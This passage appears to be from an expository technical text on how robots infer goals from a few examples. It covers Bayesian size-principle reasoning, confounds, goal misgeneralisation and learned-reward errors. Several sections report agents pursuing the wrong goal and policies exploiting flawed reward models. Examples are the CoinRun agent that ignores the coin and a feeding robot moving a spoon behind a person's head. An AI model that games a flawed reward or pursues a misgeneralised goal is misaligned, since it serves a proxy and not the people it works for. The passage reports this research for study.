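- **Single Gaussian:** a robot arm had to put a red object into a box and ignore three distractors.
- **Mixture of Gaussians:** a cursor in a two-dimensional world had to move a particular object to any one of four places.
- **Gaussian over embeddings:** the arm had to move its hand to a fixed position using only 48 × 48 pixel images, and ignore visual distractions.

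The experiments compared DisCo RL with two other methods. One was an *oracle*, a robot trained with the true reward. The other was VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to distinguish the person's examples from states in the robot's own experience, and uses the classifier's confidence as the reward. DisCo RL often matched the oracle and outperformed VICE on all three tasks. VICE often failed to learn anything, possibly because its developers had designed it for hundreds or thousands of examples. The result therefore shows an advantage with few examples, but doesn't show that a fitted distribution is better with many.

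A second set of experiments used examples to learn which part of a *new* goal counts. For each object, the program received 30 to 50 pairs of states. The second state in a pair was a complete final arrangement, and the first was an intermediate state in which that one object was already in its final place. The program fitted one Gaussian to the pairs. Given a new final arrangement *g*, the mean for the intermediate state is

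*m*₁ + *S*₁₂ *S*₂₂⁻¹ (*g* − *m*₂),

where the subscript 1 refers to the intermediate state, 2 to the final state, and *S*₁₂ to the covariance between them. In the pairs for the mug, the mug's intermediate and final positions agree, so the formula copies the mug's position from *g*. The plate's intermediate position has no connection with its final one, so the formula returns the plate's average position with a large variance, and the robot can ignore the plate until its turn comes.

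The robot placed objects one at a time in this way in tasks that included moving four blocks into a box and attaching shelves to a pole. It completed many more of these steps than VICE or a robot trained with ordinary hindsight relabelling to reach the whole final state. The comparison with hindsight relabelling is uneven, because only DisCo RL and VICE received the examples of intermediate states. But the final arrangements in the tests were new, so the program had learned which features matter in a way that it could apply to a single goal state.

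### How narrow a goal to infer

The fitted Gaussian depends only on the average and spread of the examples, so five examples and 50 examples with the same average and spread produce the same goal. Yet the larger set is much better evidence that the owner wants the mug within a few millimetres of the 10 cm mark. Bayesian models of concept learning, which psychologists developed to explain how people generalise from a few cases, also use the number of examples.

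The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, which for the robot are goal sets. Each hypothesis *h* has a prior probability P(*h*), which expresses how plausible it is before any examples. After seeing examples *X*, the learner computes

P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*X* | *h*′) P(*h*′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. To judge whether a new state would count as success, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the goal sets that contain it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) applies this model to the number game, in which people or language models see a few numbers and judge which others between 1 and 100 belong to the same concept. The hypotheses include rules such as "even numbers" and intervals such as "20 to 30".

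The term P(*X* | *h*) depends on how the examples were chosen. Under *strong sampling*, someone draws them at random from the goal set. Each example has a probability of 1/|*h*|, where |*h*| is the number of states in the set, and *n* independent examples have a probability of (1/|*h*|)ⁿ. Under *weak sampling*, the examples arise independently of the goal, and someone then checks whether they fit it. The probability of passing the check is 1 for every goal set that contains all the examples.

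Strong sampling favours smaller sets, which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called the *size principle*. In the number game, the examples 2 and 8 are both even numbers and powers of two. From 2 to 100 there are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two, so the examples favour powers of two by (50/6)², or about 69 to 1.

Suppose three photographs of the kitchen table show the same mug position and lamp setting while everything else varies. Three masks fit: "mug position" and "lamp setting", which each admit 1,024 states, and "mug position and lamp setting", which admits 256. Each photograph is four times as probable under the narrowest mask as under either of the others, so the three photographs favour it over each of them by 4³ = 64 to 1. If the owner only checked that the photographs fit the goal, they don't favour it at all. With equal priors, the robot concludes the following.

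| What has to match | States | Probability if drawn at random from the goal set | Probability if merely checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug position | 1,024 | 1.5% | 33% |
| Lamp setting | 1,024 | 1.5% | 33% |
| Both | 256 | 97% | 33% |

The ratio of 64 to 1 compares two particular goal sets, one of which names the lamp setting in the photographs. Before seeing any photograph, the robot might think the lamp is as likely to matter as not, without knowing which of the four settings the owner would want. Each setting then starts with a quarter of the probability that the lamp matters, so after three photographs the odds that it matters are 16 to 1. The first photograph shows which setting the owner would want if the lamp matters but leaves the odds even, and each later one multiplies them by four.

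The robot doesn't have to be certain how the photographs were sampled. Suppose each photograph is equally likely to have come from the goal set or from a random draw over all 4,096 states, and that any drawn at random matched the narrow goal by chance. The ratio per photograph drops from 4 to 3.4, and three photographs still favour the narrow goal by 39 to 1. If only one photograph in ten came from the goal set, three photographs would favour it by about 7 to 1.

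The size principle also helps the robot infer tolerance, which one photograph cannot show. Suppose the mug may lie either anywhere in a particular 2 cm range or only in a 0.4 cm part of it, and all the examples fall in the narrower range. Under strong sampling, two examples favour the narrower range by 5², or 25 to 1, and five examples by 5⁵, or 3,125 to 1.

### Where a robot's examples come from

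Either assumption can be reasonable for a robot. An owner who arranges the table and photographs it is choosing states from the goal set, though not really at random. If the robot instead shows the owner some old camera frames and asks which would be acceptable, the robot has chosen the states and the owner has only checked them. Those frames may share a feature only because the robot recorded them on the same afternoon, so treating them as strong evidence could lead it to infer too narrow a goal. An owner may also pick examples deliberately to teach the robot, which supports stronger inferences than random draws would.

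Methods that learn a success classifier face a related problem, which Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, state explicitly. The probability that state *s* solves the task is

P(success | *s*) = P(*s* | success) × P(success) / P(*s*),

where P(*s*) is how often the person who supplied the examples is in that state, successful or not. The examples show what successful states look like, but they don't reveal P(*s*), so the robot has to assume something about it. Many methods implicitly assume that the person visits each state as often as the robot does.

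Suppose the kitchen lamp is on 80% of the time when the owner is at home, whatever the owner is doing. It will then be on in about 80% of the owner's examples. Dividing the frequencies in the examples by those when the owner is at home gives 80/80 = 1 for lamp on and 20/20 = 1 for lamp off, which correctly shows that the lamp is irrelevant. But suppose the robot works mostly in the dark, with the lamp on in only 20% of its own recordings. If it divides by its own frequencies instead, it gets 80/20 = 4 for lamp on and 20/80 = 0.25 for lamp off, so it would judge a lit table 16 times as likely to be a success as an unlit one. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who puts things away on shelves at eye level, while the robot's recordings mostly involve shelves near the floor. The robot would wrongly infer that high shelves are more satisfactory.

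A cautious alternative is to assume the least favourable P(*s*). The best policy then tries to reach many of the example states instead of only the easiest ones, so it still works if some of the examples are wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that their method approximates this when the robot keeps collecting experience during training.

With 200 examples of success per task, their method learned simulated skills such as hammering and picking objects out of a bin, on which none of the comparison methods made any progress. In one image-based task, the robot had to reach a red object whose size and shape changed between episodes. The robot couldn't change the object, so it could never reproduce the example pictures, but it still learned to reach the object. It had therefore learned something more general from the examples than how to match a picture. Image-based versions of the harder skills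 remained difficult for every method tested.

### Whether people allow for sampling

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) applies the size principle to the meanings of new words. If a child hears three Dalmatians called "fep", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If it meant any dog, it would be what Xu and Tenenbaum call a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians, so the learner should favour the narrower meaning. A single Dalmatian would be much less of a coincidence.

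The effect should disappear if the examples aren't chosen from within the category. A second 2007 paper by Xu and Tenenbaum tested this by showing everyone three examples of the same narrow type. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word chose all three. In the other, the learner saw one example and guessed the other two. Learners generalised more narrowly when the teacher had chosen, as the theory predicts. The difference for adults was very large, at 1.49 standard deviations, but there were only 14 of them, and the 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 2.97.

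*Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) reports five replications of the adult experiment, four online and one in person. Participants learned an invented word such as "wug" for patterned shapes. The first replication analysed data from 195 people and found a difference of only 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Across all five, the effect was present but substantially smaller than in the original study. The paper also cites earlier evidence that individuals differ a good deal in their sampling assumptions. People do seem to consider where examples come from, but a robot shouldn't assume that every user does so strongly.

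Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, also found that people didn't follow the size principle consistently, though they followed it more often when told explicitly that the examples came from the category. The suspicious coincidence effect is disputed too. Lewis and Frank report that Spencer, Perone and colleagues found in 2011 that it did not hold when learners saw the examples one after another instead of all at once, perhaps because this demands more of their memory. A robot can compare stored photographs without this difficulty, so it can apply the size principle more consistently than people do, but this helps only if the examples were drawn from the goal set.

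### Explaining a few demonstrations

A recording of someone doing the task contains evidence that pictures of finished states lack. Suppose the owner moves the plate to mat 4 and then puts the mug on coaster 3. The recording shows whether the plate was blocking the way to the coaster, but the final photograph looks the same in either case. If the plate was in the way, the owner may have moved it only for that reason; otherwise, the owner probably cares where it goes.

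*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a planner to make this distinction. The method infers a short program, called an explanation, that turns any starting scene into a list of goals.

1. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, watches one or three demonstrations and proposes several explanations.
2. For each explanation, a planner works out different ways to achieve the goals in the demonstrated scene and calculates their costs, which depend on the distance travelled and the number of steps.
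3. The program scores the explanation by how reasonable the person's plan would be if the explanation were correct. The probability of a plan is proportional to exp(−β × cost), the same noisily rational assumption that inverse reinforcement learning uses.
4. The scores from all the demonstrations are multiplied together and go back to the vision-language model, which proposes better explanations.

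In their experiments, β was 0.05 and each step of a plan added 80 to its cost. If moving the plate takes two extra steps, picking it up and putting it down, the detour adds at least 160. If only the mug matters and the direct plan is possible, a plan with this detour is at most e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, times as probable as the direct plan. The detour is therefore strong evidence that the plate is part of the goal. If the plate was in the way, the direct plan is impossible, and the detour is much weaker evidence.

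The effort a plan takes does not reveal every requirement. Standing a mug upright takes hardly more effort than leaving it on its side, so a person's plan looks equally reasonable whether or not the mug has to be upright. A later version of the paper therefore also uses the probability that a plan ignoring a requirement would satisfy it by chance. If only one in ten such plans left the mug upright, three demonstrations with an upright mug would favour the requirement by 10³, or 1,000 to 1. This works like the size principle, and it could recover a requirement that the owner found too obvious to mark.

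The experiments used 35 tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world, where an agent slides coloured shapes around. In one task, the correct explanation was "move the smallest object to the centre". After one demonstration, in which the smallest object was an orange triangle, the method's leading explanations were to move the triangle, all orange objects, or the orange triangle, all of which fit the demonstration. After three demonstrations in different scenes, the top-ranked explanation was to move the smallest object by area, followed by the smallest by perimeter.

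On the 25 easier tasks, explanations inferred from three demonstrations led to success in 59% of trials in new scenes, compared with 22% for explanations that the vision-language model proposed without the planner's scores. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison shows what the planner added in 2025 but is weak evidence of how well current models would do alone.

Zandonati and colleagues also surveyed 24 people and excluded one who misunderstood the instructions. For each task, participants watched one clip and wrote what they thought the task was, then watched two more clips and revised their answer. The researchers measured comprehension, the share of answers that matched the correct explanation. A language model judged the answers of both the people and the program, and human reviewers checked its judgements.

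With three demonstrations, the program scored higher in comprehension on the easier tasks than people who had seen one clip, but lower than people who had seen three. Both the program and the unaided model were further behind people on the 10 harder tasks, which had more complex rules, such as moving the circles to the top-right corner if the scene contains a triangle and moving the boxes there if it doesn't. The program reached human level when the researchers counted a correct answer anywhere among its five best explanations. This comparison favors the program, since each person gave only one answer at a time.

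The method needs a list of every object and its properties, a detailed model of the available actions, and a demonstrator who finishes the task. If the owner holds the mug over the coaster and then changes their mind, the program assigns zero probability to the goal of putting it on the coaster.

The program's success rate was consistently higher than its comprehension, partly because an explanation that is too specific can still pass the test. If the task is to move an object to either top corner and the program infers "the top-right corner", it succeeds whenever that corner is free.

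## When every example shares an irrelevant feature

Varied examples help only with features that vary. Suppose the owner always photographs the table in the evening, with the lamp on bright. However many photographs the robot receives, the masks for mug position, for lamp setting and for both together all fit them. The lamp setting is a *confound*, an irrelevant feature that always accompanies the relevant one in the examples.

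More photographs can make the robot's inference worse. Under the size principle, ten photographs turn even odds on whether the lamp matters into odds of 4⁹, or 262,144 to 1, that the task requires it to be on bright. But the lamp was on in all ten only because the owner takes pictures in the evening, which the robot may have no way of knowing.

Examples of failure don't help if the irrelevant feature also distinguishes them from the successes. Suppose the owner photographs failures in the morning, with the mug elsewhere and the lamp off. A classifier can then separate successes from failures perfectly using only the lamp. It will also pass a test on new photographs if the owner takes them the same way.

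*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for data from several environments, such as different kitchens. It defines a number γ that measures how much the irrelevant features differ between environments when the relevant ones stay the same. If γ is 0, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are relevant. In one class of problems with enough variation, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so it quadruples when γ is halved. A few very different kitchens can therefore be more informative than many similar ones.

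### Agents that learned the wrong goal

When two goals fit the training data equally well, a learning algorithm can learn the wrong one. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

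The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal. The reward was correct throughout training, because only the coin earned anything. *CoinRun* (2023) describes the same failure in an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The layouts varied, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the rest of the level.

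It's hard to predict which feature an agent will choose. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, following colour instead of shape. But Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a larger study of 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, found that shape usually counted more than colour. It also found that agents trained on two goals in succession still favoured features of the first, even when the second didn't share them.

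The same problem can arise when a robot learns the reward itself. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 pairwise comparisons of simulated robot trajectories. A program used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

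| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. In these trajectories, moving the spoon towards the mouth looked the same as moving it towards the back of the head. The learned reward relied on the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth, rather than the distance between them. In simplified form, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scored −10, a spoon at the mouth scored 0, and a spoon 10 cm behind it scored +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

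The learned reward gave the bad feeding policy an average score of 277 and the good one only 124, so these results came from an error in the reward, not a fault in the policy's training. The reward was still highly accurate on new comparisons because they also contained few positions behind the head, so that test didn't reveal the error. In the reaching task, the policy improved drastically when irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities were removed, which works like applying a correct relevance mask.

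### The same error in recent robots

Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. It consists of many smaller datasets, each with little variety in scenes and viewpoints and little overlap with the others. A model can therefore recognise from the background which dataset a picture resembles and repeat a task from that dataset. In a simulated test, three models trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel and consistently picked up a Coke can instead.

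In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) deliberately built confounds into the training data for a real robot. A typed instruction told the robot to place a cup on the left or the right target. In the 200 training demonstrations, the purple cup always went left and the green cup always went right. In a second version, a blue towel also lay in the background whenever the cup went left. The researchers then swapped the pairings, for example by asking the robot to put the purple cup on the right. They compared SmolVLA with SmolVLA-V1, a variant built on a different vision-language model.

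| Model and confound | Success with training pairings | Success with swapped pairings | Attempted the wrong task with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, cup colour | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA, colour and towel | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1, colour and towel | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the model ignored the instruction completely, yet it would have scored perfectly on a test that used the training pairings. The difference between the models shows that which feature a model uses depends on the network as well as the data. Gerigk and colleagues trained only one copy of each model per condition, so another training run might give different figures. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several models of this kind kept a high success rate on a common benchmark after researchers removed the instruction.

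Vision-language reward models, which score a robot's behaviour from camera images and a description of the task, can also reward the wrong feature. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of trials in which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training with the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

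Robometer had seemed reliable beforehand, scoring 0.850 at separating successes from failures in general, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it scored only 0.539 at separating successes from trials with the wrong drawer. In most failures the robot made little progress, so a reward model could score well overall just by recognising that some drawer was opening. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training to 24.2% after it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found a similar weakness in general-purpose models such as GPT-5. When these models supplied the reward, robots mostly failed by learning behaviour that looked like progress without completing the task.

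### Learning from other tasks what usually matters

Experience with other tasks can supply the missing evidence. If the lamp setting made no difference in hundreds of earlier tasks, it probably makes no difference in the mug task. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced few-shot learning of objectives (FLO), which gives a success classifier this experience through *meta-training*, or practice at learning new tasks.

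1. The program picks a past task for which it has pictures of both successes and failures.
2. It shows the classifier a few of the successes. The classifier starts with the network weights θ and adjusts them to θ′ = θ − α∇*L*(θ), where *L* measures its errors on these pictures, ∇ gives the direction in which those errors grow fastest, and α sets the size of the adjustment.
3. It tests the adjusted classifier on other pictures from the same task, including failures.
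4. It changes the *starting* weights θ so that the same adjustment would produce fewer errors in the test, then moves on to another task.

If a failure in step 3 shows the mug in the wrong place on a brightly lit table, a classifier that learned in step 2 to detect the lamp's light instead of the mug's position will label it a success. Step 4 makes this mistake less likely. After training on many tasks, the classifier needs only five pictures of success, and none of failure, for a new task. The robot receives a reward when the classifier is sufficiently confident that the current picture shows success.

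The designers still influence which features the classifier learns to ignore. For one experiment, Xie and colleagues collected 122 tasks in which two objects had to be arranged in a particular way, with about 25 successes and 45 failures per task. They put the robot's arm in a random position in every picture and added random distractors to about a third of the pictures. For tasks with a rope, they varied the rope's colour and its place on the table, so that only its shape predicted success.

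The researchers compared FLO with two methods that measured how far the current image was from the closest example of success. One measured the distance between pixels, and the other measured the distance between embeddings from an encoder trained to reconstruct images. All three methods received five examples of success.

| Test | FLO | Pixel distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation to an object, success rate | 77.8% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
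| Rope shape, median error | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

An oracle that used the rope's true position had a median error of 0.16. In most of the rope tasks where FLO did poorly, the robot found a shape that the classifier wrongly accepted. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning method, because only FLO used labels from past tasks. The navigation test placed familiar objects in new combinations, so it doesn't show how well FLO would recognise new objects.

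On a real robot, FLO could arrange objects that had not appeared in meta-training, and did substantially better than the distance methods across 20 tasks. Its most common failures involved new distractors. The researchers suggest training with a wider range of distractors, which implies that the classifier had learned to ignore familiar ones better than distractors in general.

FLO relies on past tasks that resemble the new one and in which the irrelevant feature varied. If every past picture showed a lit room, meta-training provides no evidence about whether the lamp matters. Past experience can also mislead the robot when the new goal is unusual. If the lamp never mattered before and the owner now wants a well-lit reading corner, the classifier may treat the lamp in all five photographs as irrelevant.

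### Training classifiers that disagree

Without suitable past tasks, a robot can keep several explanations of the examples instead of choosing one. It can't rely on a single classifier's uncertainty to reveal the ambiguity. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a two-feature example to show that a model trained on a confound can be very confident, and wrong, when the two features no longer agree.

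*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method called DivDis and illustrates the problem with training pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort them by animal and another by background, and both would be perfectly accurate. A labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right.

DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must classify the labelled examples correctly, and the heads' answers on a second, unlabelled set of pictures must be as statistically independent as possible. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that classifies the most of these correctly.

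Suppose the robot has old, unlabelled camera frames that show the mug on coaster 3 or elsewhere and the lamp on or off, with all four combinations equally common. If both heads judge by the mug, each head's answer determines the other's, so they share 1 bit of information. They also share 1 bit if the second head gives the opposite answer to the first on every frame. Lee and colleagues therefore penalise shared information instead of rewarding disagreement. If one head judges by the mug and the other by the lamp, they share 0 bits, so training favours this pair.

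The owner can then label a frame with the mug on coaster 3 and the lamp off. If it counts as a success, the mug head is right. But both heads can be wrong. Suppose the owner wants the mug on coaster 3 *and* the lamp on. The predictions of a head that learned this rule would have 0.31 bits of mutual information with the mug head's, so training would still favour one head for the mug and one for the lamp. To show that both heads are wrong, the owner would have to reject frames that satisfy only one condition.

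The main tests involved classifying pictures, not controlling robots. In one, every waterbird in the training pictures appeared against water and every landbird against land. The researchers measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained classifiers. Separate classifiers tend to learn the same easy feature, so training several doesn't by itself produce different explanations. With four labels from outside the confounded data, DivDis also did better than two other methods did with 128.

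Other methods can work better when the confound is known and only partial. On a standard face-classification test, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group, while a competing method reached 81.1% after researchers tuned it on examples labelled with the confounding feature. Without those labels, the competing method's accuracy fell to 40.6%.

DivDis assumes that the unlabelled pictures include some where one feature appears without the other. A household robot that runs day and night could easily collect such pictures, but pictures taken only in the evening would leave the mug and the lamp confounded. An agent called ACE also learned from unlabelled experience in *CoinRun*. It continued training, without reward information, on levels where the coin was no longer always at the right-hand end, and learned to go for the coin.

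### Breaking the link deliberately

If the owner notices that the lamp is on in every photograph, adding one with the lamp off leaves only the mask for mug position. Neural networks usually need more than one exception, but they may not need many. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variation. In a maze that Langosco and colleagues tested, the goal was cheese in the top-right corner, and the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

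The confounded feature has to vary independently of the task. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions in a simulated dataset from two to ten, but gave each task its own position. One model's success rate on new pairings of task and camera position fell to zero, because the position now identified the exact task. Likewise, photographing the mug on coaster 3 under a bright lamp and the plate on mat 4 under a dim one adds variety without showing that the lamp's brightness is irrelevant to either task.

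Xing and colleagues also trained π0, a predecessor of π0.7, on a real robot with two objects, each of which always appeared from its own camera position. When they swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised this to 75%. The robot had still never seen either original object from the other camera position, so it had learned from the third object that camera position didn't determine the task. Generating artificial pictures from the missing viewpoints raised success from 20% to 55%.

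If a dataset already contains some exceptions, giving them more weight may be enough. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background, and the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw one. The researchers identified which demonstrations caused the failures and rebalanced the data, which raised success from 44% to 84%. Rebalancing would be much harder if every horizontal pull had a white background and every vertical pull had another colour.

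Gerigk and colleagues changed the training method instead of the data. They trained a second network to identify the task from the robot's visual features, and trained the visual part of the robot's model to make this harder. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide than the cup or the towel. With both confounds and swapped pairings, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for SmolVLA-V1. But the method needs task labels and an instruction that distinguishes the tasks, so it would not help a robot whose only instructions were photographs with the same confound.

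Luo and colleagues corrected the reward in a similar way. They redrew each recording so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its original place, and opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 percentage points during training. This correction requires knowing which objects matter to the task.

In the kitchen table example, a program could list the features that stayed the same in every photograph and suggest varying them. The list would be short because the example has only six features. In a real kitchen, it would also include the wallpaper, the floor, the camera height and thousands of other details, most of which the owner could not easily change. The owner would have to choose a few to vary, or the robot could ask about the ones most likely to matter.

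## Combining a goal image with an instruction

The owner can't vary thousands of details one by one, but can rule most of them out by saying "put the mug where it is in the picture". The instruction specifies that the mug's position matters, and the photograph shows what that position should be.

### What each input supplies

The instruction supplies the relevance mask *q*, and the photograph supplies the reference state *g*. The word "mug" narrows the candidates to the same three masks as a close-up of the mug would, and the word "where" then selects the one for the mug's position. Without the photograph, the instruction doesn't identify a coaster.

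Words can also express relations, which masks cannot. "To the left of the plate" describes all 1,536 states in the goal set, while a photograph shows only one. But a photograph shows distances and angles that would take many words to describe.

How much an instruction adds depends on how many tasks the scene allows. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) trained a policy with and without instructions on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. In one part of LIBERO, where ten tasks share the same scene, the policy without instructions succeeded in about 9% of trials, roughly what it would achieve by picking a task at random. In another collection, where the task can be identified from the scene, removing the instructions raised success by about 2.7 percentage points.

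### One policy for either input

The simplest way to use both kinds of goal is to train one policy that accepts either. Hindsight relabelling supplies goal images without human labelling, but somebody has to write the instructions. If an instruction and a goal image for the same task have similar embeddings, the policy can learn from unlabelled recordings how to move objects and then use those skills to follow instructions.

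*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) builds such a shared embedding by extending VIP, the encoder that estimates how much of a task remains. LIV (language-image value learning) adds a text encoder and trains it to give a video's description nearly the same embedding as the video's last frame. A robot can then measure its progress by the similarity between its current view and either a goal image or an instruction, and compute rewards from that similarity as with VIP.

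LIV was trained on 90,000 clips of people working in kitchens. On videos of robots, which were not in its training data, the similarity generally rose as the task progressed, but less smoothly for language goals than for image goals. When a planner used the language rewards in a simulated kitchen, it succeeded in 1.3% of trials. Training LIV further on recordings from that kitchen raised the success rate to 20.0%.

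Matching a sentence to a final frame has a basic weakness. "Move the metal pan to the left" describes a change, but a frame showing the pan on the left doesn't show whether it moved. The frame also contains the background, which the sentence doesn't mention.

### Matching instructions to changes

In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, Myers, He and colleagues (2023) match each instruction to a pair of images, one from the start of a recording and one from the end. Their method, GRIF, has a text encoder *f*(ℓ) for the instruction ℓ and an image encoder *h*(*s*₀, *g*) for the start image *s*₀ and goal image *g*.

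Suppose three numbers describe a kitchen: mug position, plate position and brightness. In one recording, they change from (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.5, 0.9). In another, made in a darker kitchen, they change from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.2, 0.3). The goal images differ in two of the three numbers, but the change is (0.6, 0, 0) in both recordings. Subtracting the start from the goal removes the plate position and brightness, so the instruction "move the mug to the right" can have the same embedding as both changes.

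GRIF doesn't subtract the pictures explicitly. It feeds both into a modified version of CLIP, a network that had already learned to match pictures with captions. The modified first layer initially just averages the two pictures, so training has to teach the network to compare them. It does this with a contrastive loss,

*L* = −log [exp(*C*⁺/τ) / (exp(*C*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*C*ᵢ⁻/τ))],

where *C*⁺ is the similarity between an instruction and its own pair of pictures, each *C*ᵢ⁻ is its similarity to a pair from another recording, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. A second term of the same form compares each pair of pictures with the right instruction and several wrong ones. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the correct pair has a similarity of 0.8. With three wrong pairs at 0.6, the loss is 0.74. If training lowers their similarity to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.14.

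If the wrong pairs all came from other kitchens, the network could find the right pair by recognising the objects in it, without learning which object moved. Myers and colleagues therefore took half of each batch from recordings in their stored order, which put many recordings of the same scene together.

The training data included 7,000 recordings labelled with instructions and 47,000 without. The encoders were trained on the labelled recordings, then kept fixed while the policy learned to imitate the robot's actions. The policy was trained with instructions on the labelled recordings and with goal images on all the recordings.

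The real-robot tests used 15 instructions that were not in the training data, across three scenes. The table compares GRIF with the two strongest alternatives. LLfP trains one policy on both goal images and instructions without matching their embeddings. BC-Z pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together but doesn't push those of mismatched pairs apart.

| Objects in the scene | Instructions | GRIF | BC-Z | LLfP |
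|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, pepper, towel, pot | 8 | 59 of 80 | 27 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Mushroom, towel, spoon, pot | 3 | 26 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Towel | 4 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

GRIF significantly outperformed every alternative on 8 of the 15 instructions and did about as well as the best alternative on the others. A policy trained with an ordinary imitation method on only the labelled recordings failed every trial. When the alternatives failed, the robot often reached for the wrong object or put the right one in the wrong place.

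Myers and colleagues tested whether the start image mattered by training a version that matched instructions to the goal image alone. They write that this version failed almost completely, but their detailed results for the first scene list 33 successes in 80 trials, which is still well below GRIF's 59. GRIF trained without the unlabelled recordings succeeded in only 38 trials, mainly because the robot handled objects less skilfully.

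The method needs relatively few labels to connect words with changes. In a separate test, the network ranked 256 pairs of pictures by how well they matched an instruction. The correct pair was among the top five 86% of the time after training on 7,000 labels, 73% after 3,000, and 52% after 1,000.

### What a change still leaves open

As in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, comparing two pictures removes only what stayed the same. If the lamp dims while someone moves the mug, the change in the example above becomes (0.6, 0, −0.6), and the two pictures alone don't show that the dimming was incidental.

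Labelled examples can help if the incidental changes vary between them, but they can't separate the task from an incidental change that always accompanies it. For example, the robot's arm always finishes on the right after it moves a mug to the right.

Some requirements are for something to stay the same. If the owner wants the plate to stay on mat 2, the plate looks the same in both pictures, just like a plate that the owner doesn't care about. Myers and colleagues add that their method is poorly suited to instructions about *how* to do something, such as "pour the water slowly", because the start and end pictures don't show the speed.

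In the tests, the policy also received only an instruction, without a photograph. So although it could learn from goal images in training, it couldn't use one in the tests to find out exactly where the owner wanted the mug.

### Giving the policy both inputs

A policy that takes both a goal image and an instruction could follow "put the mug where it is in the picture". *GIFT* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) adds a goal image to existing policies that follow typed instructions. An image editor makes the goal image from the robot's first camera view and the instruction. The policy's image encoder turns the goal image and the current view into lists of numbers, and the program subtracts one from the other. The result goes through a new layer whose weights start at zero, so the goal image has no effect at first and can't disrupt what the policy has already learned. Training gradually increases its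 influence.

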